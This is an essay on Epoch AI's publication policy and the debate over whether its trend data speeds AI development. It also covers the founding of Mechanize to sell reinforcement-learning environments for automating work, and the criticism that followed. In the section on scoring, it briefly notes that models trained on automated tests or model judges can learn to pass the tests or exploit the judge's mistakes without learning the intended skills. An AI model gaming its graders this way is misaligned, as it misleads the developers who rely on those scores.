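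The title belonged to a chart in The Economist's briefing *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022). The chart plots the estimated training compute of AI systems since 1950 and credits the founders' paper from that February. Their dataset recorded how much compute each system had used but not what the compute had achieved, so it couldn't show that scale was a blessing. The evidence that bigger models worked better came from the performance of the models themselves, above all OpenAI's GPT-3. The briefing also quoted critics of scaling, including Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who complained of a field "unquestioningly saying that bigger is better".

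The article is therefore weak evidence that Epoch's data created hype. It does show that Epoch had little control over how others presented its work. Even if its staff worded a paper soberly, a newspaper could still put a cheerful heading on the chart.

### How Epoch decided what to publish

Sevilla replied the same day with Epoch's publication policy:

1. Staff announced that they intended to publish a paper or blog post, and any colleague could object.
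2. They discussed the objection. If they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, they didn't publish.
3. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice.
4. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

Publication was thus the default. Sevilla didn't name the partners, or say who decided if staff still disagreed after hearing their advice.

Another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often anyone had objected and what had come of it. Sevilla recalled three in-depth discussions, none of which had led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three occasions when staff had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. He thought staff were generally good at noticing early when something might be controversial, or when they could present it in "a less conspicuous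 framing".

Epoch was only about three months old, so its record was short. Three discussions had led to no change, which could mean that the review was too weak to change anything or that staff had already removed the risky material. The dropped projects and edits support the second explanation, but outsiders can't check it because Sevilla didn't say what they were about. Stein-Perlman was surprised that the stated policy dealt with blocking finished work, since editing seemed a more likely remedy. Sevilla agreed that most discussions would probably end in edits.

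Sevilla had also strongly downvoted Stein-Perlman's question. He explained that he wanted to discourage further talk on the subject, and that people shouldn't ask organisations whether they have secret projects, because those that do might have to lie. He then decided he was overthinking it and withdrew the downvotes. Still, an organisation that holds back hazardous research can't easily prove it without hinting at what the research was, so readers had to take Epoch's restraint largely on trust.

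### Did companies need any encouragement?

In a second reply under Sevilla and colleagues' announcement, Sevilla wrote that he wished more people in AI thought about how publications can do harm. But he believed that effective altruists, and the AI safety community in particular, had become too cautious. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Major companies already have huge incentives to scale, so talking about scaling is unlikely to make them invest much more.
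- People concerned with AI safety would benefit from the best guesses of those who spend the most time on the subject.
- Epoch and others working on AI strategy should therefore be somewhat more open than was usual at the time.

Sevilla added that Epoch still had to consider how its work could cause harm, so someone could accept his argument and still withhold a particular paper.

There was good evidence for the first premise in the briefing that ofer had mentioned. The Economist reported that American venture capitalists had put a record $115 billion into AI companies in 2021, before the founders published their paper, and that Nvidia executives were already talking about models that would cost $1 billion to train. (The $115 billion went to AI companies of all kinds, many of which would never train a large model.)

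But Sevilla's premise covers only major companies, and ofer had asked about "many people". A chart is more likely to change the mind of a fund manager or a minister, who can't see the benefits of scaling in their own experiments as a leading laboratory can. Beliefs about scaling had changed before. According to The Economist, many people thought adding parameters was bringing diminishing returns until models such as BERT showed otherwise. If new evidence could change experts' minds, it could presumably change investors' minds too, although Epoch's evidence doesn't always encourage scaling. Later in 2022, its researchers warned that developers might run out of text.

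### A small effect on a large sum

Even a small effect of publication on investment could amount to a lot of money. If publicity had added 0.1% to the $115 billion, the extra $115 million would have been almost 60 times Epoch's first grant.

The same percentage looks much less alarming when converted into time, which matters more to people who want longer to prepare for dangerous AI. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year, Epoch's current estimate for frontier language models, and publicity causes a one-off increase on top of that. Developers then reach any given level of compute earlier by

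years gained = log(1 + increase) / log 5

An extra 0.1% of compute brings the date forward by about five hours, 1% by about two days and 10% by about three weeks. A lasting change in the growth rate would matter more, because it compounds. If growth rose from 5× to 5.1× a year, developers would reach the level expected in six years nearly four weeks early.

Nobody has measured which of these cases, if any, is close to Epoch's real effect, so the calculation is mainly useful for identifying what people disagree about. Someone who expects a one-off effect of less than 1% has little reason to worry about timing, so critics need to argue that the effect is much larger or that it builds up over time.

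### Did safety researchers need the estimates, and did they need them in public?

The second premise also had some support. Before the founders' 2022 paper, there were conflicting published estimates of how fast training compute was growing. In a *Time* profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Henshall (2024) quotes Sevilla's surprise that "there was no one doing systematic analysis" of recent trends in machine learning. Coefficient Giving later used Epoch's estimates, which is the kind of benefit he had predicted.

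Safety researchers needed good estimates, but Epoch didn't have to publish them to meet that need. Its policy allowed private sharing, so staff could have sent their best guesses to researchers and funders they trusted. This would have left out useful people Epoch didn't know and made mistakes harder to find. The analyst who calculated catch-up progress for MIRI came across apparent errors in Epoch's database only because it was public. Governments also can't easily justify a policy with figures that nobody else may see. These are better reasons for publishing than the ones Sevilla gave in 2022, because they explain why private sharing wouldn't have been enough.

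Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher quoted in Epoch's first impact report, praised its work for meticulously analysing trends "rather than speculating". More reliable analysis strengthens the arguments both for and against publishing openly, because it is more useful to people planning for the risks of AI and also to people who want to invest in AI or build it.

### The wider argument about acceleration

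The AI safety community was having a broader debate about whether safety-minded researchers should do work that also makes AI more capable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post on LessWrong, rejected two common defences of such work. The first is that it matters little if others would soon do the same. As an example, the post cited an essay by the safety researcher Paul Christiano on RLHF, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The second is that researchers should get as much as they can out of existing systems, so that a sudden jump in capability doesn't take people by surprise. The post argued that the harms were much greater than they might seem, and that a merely plausible argument wasn't enough to justify advancing AI.

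Unlike RLHF, Epoch's charts of past training runs don't make any model better, and they can make AI progress less surprising without anyone having to build a more powerful system. The difference is smaller for scaling-law research and for benchmarks like FrontierMath, because developers can use both directly in their work.

The post sets a standard of proof that is harder for Epoch to meet than its own 2022 policy. Under that policy, staff held work back if they concluded that publishing it would do more harm than good. Read strictly, the post would require them to hold work back until they had a strong case that publishing it would not do more harm than good. The two rules lead to the same decision when the effects are clear, but the effects of publishing trend data rarely are, and Epoch's rule then favours publishing.

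In a reply to an Alignment Forum user, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a compromise in which Epoch could publish the final results of an analysis but keep the data it got from companies private, to give less help to people building more capable AI (deep, *All of deep's Comments + Replies*). This would protect technical details but make the results harder to check. It wouldn't address ofer's concern, since the headline result is what excites people.

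### From AI strategists to everyone

By October 2024 Sevilla was conceding more. In episode 37 of AXRP, a podcast about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, host Daniel Filan asked him whether Epoch's research might help people develop AI faster. Sevilla said this was true "to an extent", because people who understand AI better can build better AI, but he thought companies already knew much of what Epoch published. He described a trade-off in which AI might arrive sooner but everyone would be better informed and better prepared.

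He was also less sure that faster progress would be bad. In 2022 he had argued that publication was unlikely to cause much extra investment, which implied that such investment could be harmful. In 2024 he could see reasons to slow down and gain time to think, and reasons to move quickly towards AI that could help make later systems safe. "Right now I'm just very confused," he told Filan.

Filan then brought up research on geopolitical forecasting, in which people who concentrate on forecasting can do about as well as intelligence analysts with classified information. He asked whether Epoch might understand AI trends better than the companies do. Sevilla thought so to some extent, because companies look at the trees while Epoch looks at the forest. This is awkward for his earlier answer, since a better overview would be new to the companies too. The two answers can both be right if they apply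 to different information. A company knows how much compute it used for its own model, but it can still learn from a comparison with its rivals, and Google DeepMind later paid for research that made such comparisons easier.

In June 2025 Epoch AI turned the point about what companies know into a positive argument for publishing, saying it would narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else. Sevilla also listed reaching "audiences we would not have thought of" as an advantage, although he had said in the podcast that an organisation must think hard about its lack of control over how people use its research.

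In 2022 Epoch wrote mainly for people working on AI strategy, but its intended audience grew after that. In 2024 Sevilla told Henshall that he wanted "to motivate everyone to think more rigorously about AI" and to take seriously the possibility of drastic change within decades. By 2025 he was addressing investors too. Epoch AI's staff profile, *Jaime Sevilla*, lists two newsletter essays he co-wrote in 2026 on questions that would interest shareholders at least as much as safety researchers: whether AI companies can become profitable, and whether demand for computing will outrun supply.

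A larger audience brings larger benefits. The Dutch government, for instance, cited Epoch's work in its 2024 policy paper on generative AI, according to Henshall. But that audience also includes investors. If insiders already know the figures, publishing them won't speed insiders up much. Most investors, however, are outsiders. They are among the people Epoch wants to inform, and some use its data. Telling them that AI may soon transform the economy both warns them and gives them a reason to invest. Neither Sevilla's 2022 premise about major companies nor the 2025 one about insiders shows that the effect on investment is small.

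It is unclear whether Epoch's staff can still delay a publication by objecting to it. Epoch AI's 2025 account of how it works doesn't mention the procedure, and none of its five questions for choosing partners is about harm from publication. The only exceptions to openness it describes are for sensitive government work and company secrets. In AXRP, Sevilla said Epoch had a working model of AI's effect on the economy but wouldn't release it until staff had checked it thoroughly. These reasons for withholding work concern confidentiality and accuracy, whereas the 2022 policy was about harm. Staff may still follow that policy without publicizing it.

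## What is Mechanize, and how does it relate to the founders' work at Epoch?

On 17 April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced a startup called Mechanize. Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, and Erdil still worked at Epoch, while Barnett had recently left. They wrote that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy", and that they wanted the benefits of automation "as soon as possible" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Mechanize's purpose was to speed AI up, whereas three years earlier Sevilla, Besiroglu's co-founder at Epoch, had defended Epoch's openness by arguing that talk of scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more.

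The founders planned to start with office work, which doesn't need robots. They were unusually open about their aim of automating jobs. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, opens by recalling executives who used to insist that their AI tools would help workers, not replace them.

Mechanize's backers, according to the announcement, included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch. A company job advertisement on Startup.jobs also lists Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

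Barnett and colleagues called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals are a poor guide to what Mechanize could earn. Mechanize sells to AI companies, not to employers, and if AI does a job for a tenth of the old wage, AI companies collect only that tenth. Fortune (2026) cites a projection that the reinforcement-learning market will grow from $11.6 billion in 2025 to more than $90 billion by 2034. That $90 billion is about 0.15% of the $60 trillion that workers earn worldwide.

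### How a task becomes a training environment

Besides its automatic score, a reinforcement-learning environment needs a goal and some tools. Deeptune, a competitor, told Fortune that it builds "flight simulators for AI". The founders' clearest example of their own approach is what they call replication training, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program. For an encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code, it could work like this:

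1. Engineers write a detailed specification of the tool and keep the original program as a reference.
2. The model receives the specification and a programmer's tools, such as a text editor and a way to run code, and writes its own version.
3. A grading program feeds the same inputs to both versions. If they behave identically, the attempt scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
4. The model tries the task many times, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely.

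DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, made 64 attempts at each task. In a simple version of this kind of training, the weight of each attempt is

weight = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 64 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, however much compute they used.

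This is why Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expect developers to begin with data from professionals doing the job. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will fail all 64 attempts about 94% of the time. That figure falls to 53% at one success in a hundred, and to nearly zero at one in ten. Human examples can raise the model's success rate enough for trial and error to start working.

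The founders want to do much more than copy programs. The Decoder describes their goal as a simulated digital office where an AI agent learns to plan, delegate and fix its mistakes, until it can join a team as a "drop-in remote worker".

### Why the founders think environments are the bottleneck

AI models in 2025 did well on coding tests but still needed close supervision on real projects. Erdil and colleagues blamed the training data. They argued that a developer with today's chips but only the text available in 1980 couldn't have trained GPT-4, and that the supply of training environments was similarly inadequate. Many environments had no internet access, used office software with basic features missing, or couldn't include more than two people. The founders expected models to generalise better once trained in thousands of varied environments, as language models had after training on large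 amounts of varied text.

They also estimated how much work the environments would have to contain, as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil explained in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working day and night would need about six years to do them. The reinforcement learning used about 6e23 FLOP, so a training run a thousand times larger, about as big as the largest ordinary training runs, would need

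6 years × (6e26 / 6e23) = 6,000 years

of tasks. The founders rounded this up to 10,000 years and compared it with the work that went into the video game GTA V or Windows Server 2008. But these are years without sleep. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 of them would take people about 44,000 years, so the comparison is too favourable if the figures for those products are in ordinary working years.

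The estimate also assumes that developers would make about as many attempts at each task in a larger run as DeepSeek did. If they made ten times as many, 600 years of tasks would be enough. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that they had little data on this.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, then considered what a developer should pay for a task. They expected an attempt to run to about 500,000 tokens within a year, and they valued the compute at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged its customers:

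500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

If the developer reused the task in five runs, it would spend $2,400 on compute. Erdil and colleagues argued that buying a poor task for $100 would waste most of that compute spending, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The essay is right that expensive compute makes bad tasks more costly, but that doesn't mean a developer should spend as much on the task as on the compute. The right amount depends on how much a better task improves the model, which the essay doesn't estimate. xAI's price may also include a profit, in which case the compute costs xAI less than $15. The founders also stood to profit from their advice, because they were selling the kind of task they said developers should buy.

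### Why others doubt it

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* addresses people who think reinforcement learning has disappointed so far only because the environments were bad, and makes fun of the claim that the next set will finally be good enough. Its author no longer expects rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning on software tasks to push AI progress well above its existing trend. The two sides could test their disagreement about environments by comparing models trained with the same amount of compute, some on cheap environments and others on expensive ones.

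Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to learn from text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that in ordinary training a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may have to write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a result. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so if each attempt reaches 500,000 tokens, as the founders forecast, the model gets at most one bit per attempt.

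Inefficient training can still be worth paying for. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. If so, the method can drive progress for a long time, but this doesn't show that it will work equally well for every kind of job.

Scoring is the harder problem. Suppose a customer asks for a booking website but has only a vague idea of what it should do. A program can check whether the pages load, but it can't easily check whether the developer asked the right questions or whether another engineer will be able to maintain the code in two years. A model trained only on automated tests learns to pass them, but it may not learn the skills they don't measure. A person or a second model could judge those skills, but people are slow, and the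 trained model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

The founders accept much of this. Erdil and colleagues wrote that without a way to grade such work, nobody can know whether an AI could act as an independent engineer. They expected replication training to produce models that can build complex software from precise instructions. They doubted that it would be enough to automate all labour, but hoped it would lead to a better method. Their case for environments is therefore fairly strong for programming, but much more speculative for management and other jobs where people disagree about what counts as good work.

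### The company by late 2026

Mechanize has kept its focus on programming. In mid-2026 it was recruiting engineers to build environments and tests for "frontier coding agents", at salaries of $300,000 to $400,000. It offered $500,000 for a researcher to build tests for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want. It was also recruiting people to fill out paperwork and run errands, at $200,000 each.

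Mechanize sells to AI developers. Signalbase, a site that tracks company funding, describes the customers as "leading AI labs" but doesn't name them. Their identity matters because an environment that one company buys exclusively affects the industry differently from one that every developer can use.

The funding figures come mostly from sites that collect business news, and the sites disagree. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* reports a $9.1 million raise at a $500 million valuation, announced on 24 April 2026. At that price, the new investors would own less than 2% of the company. Distill Intelligence names them as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, while Signalbase credits the same sum to Friedman and Collison, who were among the original backers. Both could be right if the total combines several investments. The Distill Intelligence page also lists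 a story about a startup worth $750 million, which may be a different seller of training environments.

Estimates of the workforce also vary. The company's advertisement on Startup.jobs gave a figure of about 20 people in June 2026, while Rocketlist's *Mechanize, Inc* gave 40 in August. Even 20 people on the advertised base salary of $350,000 would cost $7 million a year, so $9.1 million would last about 15 months, not counting bonuses or rent. A company hiring at that rate probably has either substantial income from customers or investors it hasn't announced.

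The founders show no sign of having given up their original aim. They have always described software engineering as a first step, though an odd one. Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write most code soon, but thought the whole profession might be among the last white-collar jobs to disappear, because engineers also decide what to build and work with other people.

### Why automate everything?

The founders are betting that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The phrase echoes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would act like a country of geniuses and compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. The founders argue that research is a small part of the economy, and that even brilliant researchers have to wait for experiments, factories and equipment. An AI that could do accounting, sales and customer support would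 affect far more of the work people are paid to do.

Their case for very fast growth uses a standard idea in economics. Suppose output depends on machines *K* and workers *L*:

output = K^0.4 × L^0.6

If companies double their machines but not their workers, output rises by only 32%. If they double both, output doubles. A country can't build more people, so adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains. But if AI can do everything a worker does, companies can build more workers too. They can then use the extra output to build more machines and AI workers, and the returns no longer shrink.

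Economists often use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times faster than today's. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. Others besides the founders have raised this idea. The economists Trammell, at Stanford, and Korinek, at the University of Virginia, write that recent advances have raised the possibility of a transformation as profound as the Industrial Revolution.

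Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments while at Epoch, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence wasn't justified, partly because regulation or physical shortages might prevent it. The Mechanize announcement also assumes that AI can replace workers, but it describes explosive growth as the "likely" result of full automation and doesn't mention these doubts.

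The founders' account of wages also depends on how far automation goes. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, reports that Besiroglu told TechCrunch wages would rise because people would be more valuable in jobs AI couldn't do. Six months later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, wrote that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to live. The two claims are compatible if wages rise while some jobs still need people, then fall once none do. The founders still expected most people to be better off, because they would have other sources of income, such as investments. Besiroglu had also mentioned rents and government welfare. Someone who owns no shares or property would have to rely on welfare, so the prediction depends on what governments decide.

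The founders' belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match skilled people at every mental task) is still relatively far off helped make the company look sensible to them. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with the founders but thought the decision to start the company followed naturally from their views, especially this one. A founder who expects decades of gradual automation has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control and more reason to regret each year of delay.

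In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) went further, arguing that full automation is inevitable and that people can only choose whether to hasten it. Luke Drago rejected this in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Even if full automation is inevitable, its timing could matter a great deal to the people living through it.

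### The GATE model

In March 2025, a month before the launch, Epoch released GATE, an economic model of AI automation. All three founders had worked on it, along with Sevilla and other colleagues. It links investment, automation and output in a loop:

1. Companies invest part of the economy's output in chips and in research on better hardware and software.
2. This investment raises effective compute.
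3. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
4. Output rises, so there is more to invest the next year.

In an online version, people can change assumptions such as how much effective compute full automation would take. With the default settings, the best policy is to invest far more in AI than companies were spending.

A much simpler calculation shows why the last few tasks matter so much in a model of this kind. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks at almost no cost, and the workers it replaces move to the tasks that remain. Output then grows by a factor of

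1 / (1 − f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where *σ* measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. At zero, it needs every task in fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output if *σ* = 0 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× |

In either column, going from 90% to 99% multiplies output as much as going from nothing to 90%. This supports the founders' decision to aim for complete automation. It also makes their forecast depend on the tasks that are hardest to score, where reinforcement learning has the weakest record.

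The calculation assumes that a displaced accountant can do any job that remains. If the remaining jobs need rare skills, or if a shortage of land, electricity or permits limits production, extra workers will add little and the gains will be far smaller. Shortages also affect the growth argument, because companies can't add land the way they can add AI workers. GATE's planners also know in advance what AI will earn, so the model leaves out the investor caution that Edelman and Ho expected to slow spending.

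GATE also differs from the founders' essays for Mechanize on what automation requires. In the model, AI can do more tasks once developers have enough effective compute. In the essays, the founders argue that compute will be wasted unless developers also get much better training environments. If the founders are right, GATE leaves out a separate cost of automation, which Mechanize expects its customers to pay.

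### What came from Epoch

The founders brought ideas from Epoch to Mechanize. In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch's newsletter that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, not from research, and this became the central bet of the Mechanize announcement. Epoch's 2024 scaling report had also cited the $60 trillion in world wages as a reason companies might pay for enormous training runs, and the founders used the figure in the announcement to attract investors.

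Mechanize has also used Epoch's data. The forecast of 500,000 tokens per attempt relies on Epoch's finding that the length of models' answers on such tasks was growing about fivefold a year. Competitors can use that finding just as easily, so it gives Mechanize no private advantage, but Mechanize's use of it shows that a company trying to speed up automation finds Epoch's trend data useful.

Skills and contacts are harder to trace. Besiroglu had helped run FrontierMath, and experience with automatically marked problems is useful for building training environments. Friedman had paid for the FrontierMath pilot before he invested in Mechanize. He may have met Besiroglu through Epoch, although well-connected AI researchers have other ways to meet investors. Besiroglu's reputation came largely from Epoch, and the Fortune report on Mechanize's launch introduced him as Epoch's co-founder.

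The three founders of Mechanize moved from studying automation to pursuing it, and *You Better Mechanize* calls the company a "pivot" from their earlier work. Dyos reports that one X user called the launch "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI. The launch does not confirm that, and there is no public evidence that the founders took private data, code or unpublished research.

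Some forum users have made the unverified claim that Mechanize's work began inside Epoch. The timing makes the question reasonable, since Erdil wrote at the launch that he and Besiroglu would stay at Epoch for "another month or so". They must have planned the company and approached investors before announcing it, but they could have done that in their own time. Showing that Mechanize's products began at Epoch would require dated code, design documents or messages from before the founders left, or an account from a colleague who saw the work.

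## What did critics object to after Mechanize, and do the objections hold?

Mechanize's launch in April 2025 angered many people in the AI safety community. Dyos quotes Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, who told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." On the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, people argued about whether the founders had betrayed anyone, and if so, whom.

Critics made five main complaints. They said that the founders had taken knowledge gained with safety funding and used it to speed up AI, that Epoch had misled its donors, that it was now riskier to share knowledge with forecasters, that Epoch's research was no longer impartial, and that Mechanize itself would harm workers or hasten dangerous AI. A person can accept any of these and reject the rest. The complaints about funding depend on what sort of organisation Epoch was.

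### Was Epoch ever a safety organisation?

Epoch was close to the AI safety community in its early days. When Sevilla and colleagues announced it in 2022, they said they were working closely with Open Philanthropy and the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities. One of their two advisers came from Open Philanthropy. In the comments, Sevilla argued for more openness and wrote that "we would benefit", apparently including himself in the AI safety community. Epoch's staff wrote in the *2022 impact report* that they wanted to "enable better governance", partly by studying which levers could influence AI progress.

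Open Philanthropy also treated Epoch as part of its work on AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* reproduces its description of the first grant, which places Epoch within the "focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The description of a later $4.1 million grant, in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, uses the same category. But both describe the work itself as studying trends and forecasting advanced AI, with the later one adding AI's economic impacts, and neither mentions slowing AI down.

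Epoch raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and was still recruiting there in December 2024. Its job advertisements described research and data work. One was for an economist who would model AI automation and report to Besiroglu, so Epoch's interest in automation was public. In *Epoch AI is hiring for multiple roles*, merilalama (2024) advertised a job making Epoch's data hub "the go-to source for information and analysis on AI trends". Others sometimes applied the safety label, as when the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Researcher / Senior Researcher* listed an Epoch job under "AI safety & policy". In a more recent advertisement, Epoch described its mission as building a public knowledge base for "policymakers, industry leaders, and society at large".

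One forum user saw no specific reference to the AI safety community in Epoch's fundraising and recruitment posts on the forum, but thought readers could reasonably assume some shared purpose when an organisation asked them for money and staff without a disclaimer.

That assumption was reasonable, but Epoch doesn't seem to have promised anything of the kind. People worried about AI risk funded it because they wanted forecasts. Neither its forecasting work nor its funding commits it to slowing AI down or requires its staff to believe that AI is dangerous.

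### Knowledge gained with safety funding

One forum user tried to explain why people were calling the founders traitors. The user said the founders had taken money from people who wanted to slow AI down and were now allegedly using the results to speed it up. Another critic of Mechanize doubted that Open Philanthropy had ever aimed to slow AI down. The first user then revised the charge, saying the funders had wanted to learn from capability trends how to make AI safer.

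Barnett denied that he had ever redirected money intended for slowing AI down. He wrote that Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to meaningfully use benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had paid him contained nothing about slowing AI. A critic replied, correctly, that "meaningfully" left him a lot of room to use that material. Mechanize has used at least one of Epoch's published findings, but no critic has identified any private material that it used.

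Defenders also pointed out that the founders had never hidden their views. Barnett had debated AI risk on the forum for years. One listener to a recorded debate between him and Erdil thought they came close to openly mocking the standard arguments about AI takeover. Erdil argued in a podcast that companies can shape an AI's preferences in a way they can't shape a worker's. If funders had worried about such opinions, they could have asked about them.

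This is a good answer to anyone who says the founders misrepresented their beliefs. But funders could have known that a researcher doubted the risks without expecting him to start a company to automate all work. The answer also defends Barnett better than Besiroglu, who had been associate director since Epoch's launch and shared responsibility for how it presented itself. The user who had revised the charge came to a similar view, and wasn't sure that Barnett had behaved badly.

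Barnett thought it absurd that past funding should bind him forever to his funders' preferences. Another forum user suggested that an obligation could last for a limited time. If a young lawyer learned the job at an environmental group and then went straight to a timber company for a big pay rise, many environmentalists would call it a betrayal. Governments sometimes restrict what officials can do after they leave, to prevent even the appearance of misconduct. But the same forum user would probably have cleared Barnett. Officials also usually know about such restrictions when they take the job, and nobody has shown that Epoch's staff agreed to anything similar.

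### Did Epoch owe its donors a refund?

One commenter argued that even if everyone had acted honestly, Epoch might spend donations on work that the donors would no longer have supported. In February 2023 it was trying to raise enough money to last until September 2025, and its views could change during that time. The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves to the centre and spends progressives' money promoting its new position.

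The comparison is weak because donors to a campaign group pay for its position, while Epoch's donors paid for data and forecasts, which it continued to produce. The commenter accepted that Epoch's change was smaller and that it was easier to argue Epoch's donors had received what they paid for. Another user asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, should also repay its donors because it had decided to focus on AI. A refund would be easier to justify if Epoch had broken a specific promise or spent a grant on something other than its intended purpose, but critics haven't produced evidence of either.

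After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a LessWrong commenter repeated a version of the complaint, writing that Mechanize's founders had "basically" used the funder's money to develop a startup idea. When someone asked for a source, the commenter agreed that it would be wrong to suggest the funder had knowingly paid for Mechanize. The commenter still thought the founders' salaries had probably supported early work on the company, but couldn't find evidence that the founders had worked directly on automating jobs while at Epoch. Their known research there, on the economics of automation, was the kind of work Epoch advertised.

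Critics also expected the episode to cost Epoch support. One argued that a funder worried about catastrophic risks now had less reason to think that Epoch did more good than harm, so it might struggle to raise money. Its largest donor has since become more generous. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, grants from Coefficient Giving came to:

| Period | Grants |
| --- | --- |
| June 2022 to March 2025 | $13.3 million |
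| April 2025 | $8.5 million |
| March to October 2026 | $26.1 million |

Epoch gives only the month of the April 2025 grant, so the grant may have come before or after Mechanize launched. The 2026 grants came long afterwards, when Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, almost certainly knew about the dispute. Those grants make it unlikely that Coefficient Giving feels cheated, though they don't mean it approves of Mechanize.

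### Sharing knowledge with people who disagree

Another critic focused on trust. Forecasters benefit from hiring people with different views, who can correct each other's biases, and learn more when outsiders speak to them freely. The critic argued that such hiring and openness become harder if people less worried about AI join, learn from everyone else and then use that knowledge to profit from faster AI development. The critic called this "burning of the commons" and concluded that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire.

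An Epoch employee replied that this would create "an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for whatever they think is best, and that it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts by committed safety advocates. The critic answered that deciding whom to believe was separate from deciding whom to fund, so safety advocates could read good forecasts by anyone without funding work they thought did more harm than good.

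That answer protects readers from the bubble, but it does not protect the organisation. If safety funders support only forecasters who share their worries, those forecasters will have fewer colleagues to tell them when they are wrong. The critic acknowledged this drawback and said the founders' actions had left no good options.

Others suggested professional rules like those for doctors and lawyers. A doctor's duty covers specific information, such as a patient's records, but a general rule against using knowledge in ways that the people who shared it would dislike could cover almost anything. One commenter asked whether people who left OpenAI over safety concerns should also use their experience only in ways that OpenAI would approve of. Most critics of Mechanize would presumably say no. A rule that protects particular confidences is easier to defend, but nobody has pointed to a confidence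 that the founders broke.

Some commenters thought Epoch should have managed its staff differently. One suggested that it should have avoided harmful projects, such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, and not given Besiroglu the authority to start them. The commenter was guessing about who had made such decisions, and following the suggestion would have required Epoch to treat a co-founder as a risk from the beginning.

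### Sevilla's own views

The dispute soon reached Epoch's director. In April 2025 Sevilla set out his personal beliefs about AI on X:

- He expected AI to automate nearly all of society's work by about 2045, with very significant benefits by 2030.
- He put the chance that AI would turn out bad for people on balance at 15%.
- He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover. He worried more about concentration of power and about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles.
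- He doubted that developers would align AI with human wishes in a robust way.
- He opposed export controls and wanted many developers to build AI as a general-purpose technology.
- On balance, he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit earlier.

He gave a personal reason for the last point. He wrote, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI", and said that for some older relatives it might matter a lot whether very rapid growth came in 10 years or 20. He said he wouldn't endanger his family and the current generation for a small reduction in long-term risk, but added that such a decision shouldn't be his alone.

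On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sevilla explained that these weren't Epoch's views and that its staff disagreed with one another. He had helped start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He wrote that he had tried to be open about this, but that he often changed his mind and it took time to tell people about every change.

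Some readers were disappointed that Sevilla gave special weight to his own family, since effective altruists generally try to value everyone's welfare equally. One compared him to a politician, who may favour his mother at home but not when he writes laws. Others replied that hardly anyone in the movement loves strangers as much as relatives, and that Epoch couldn't benefit Sevilla's family without benefiting many others. The second reply is mostly right, although faster AI might particularly benefit older people, who have less time to wait for it.

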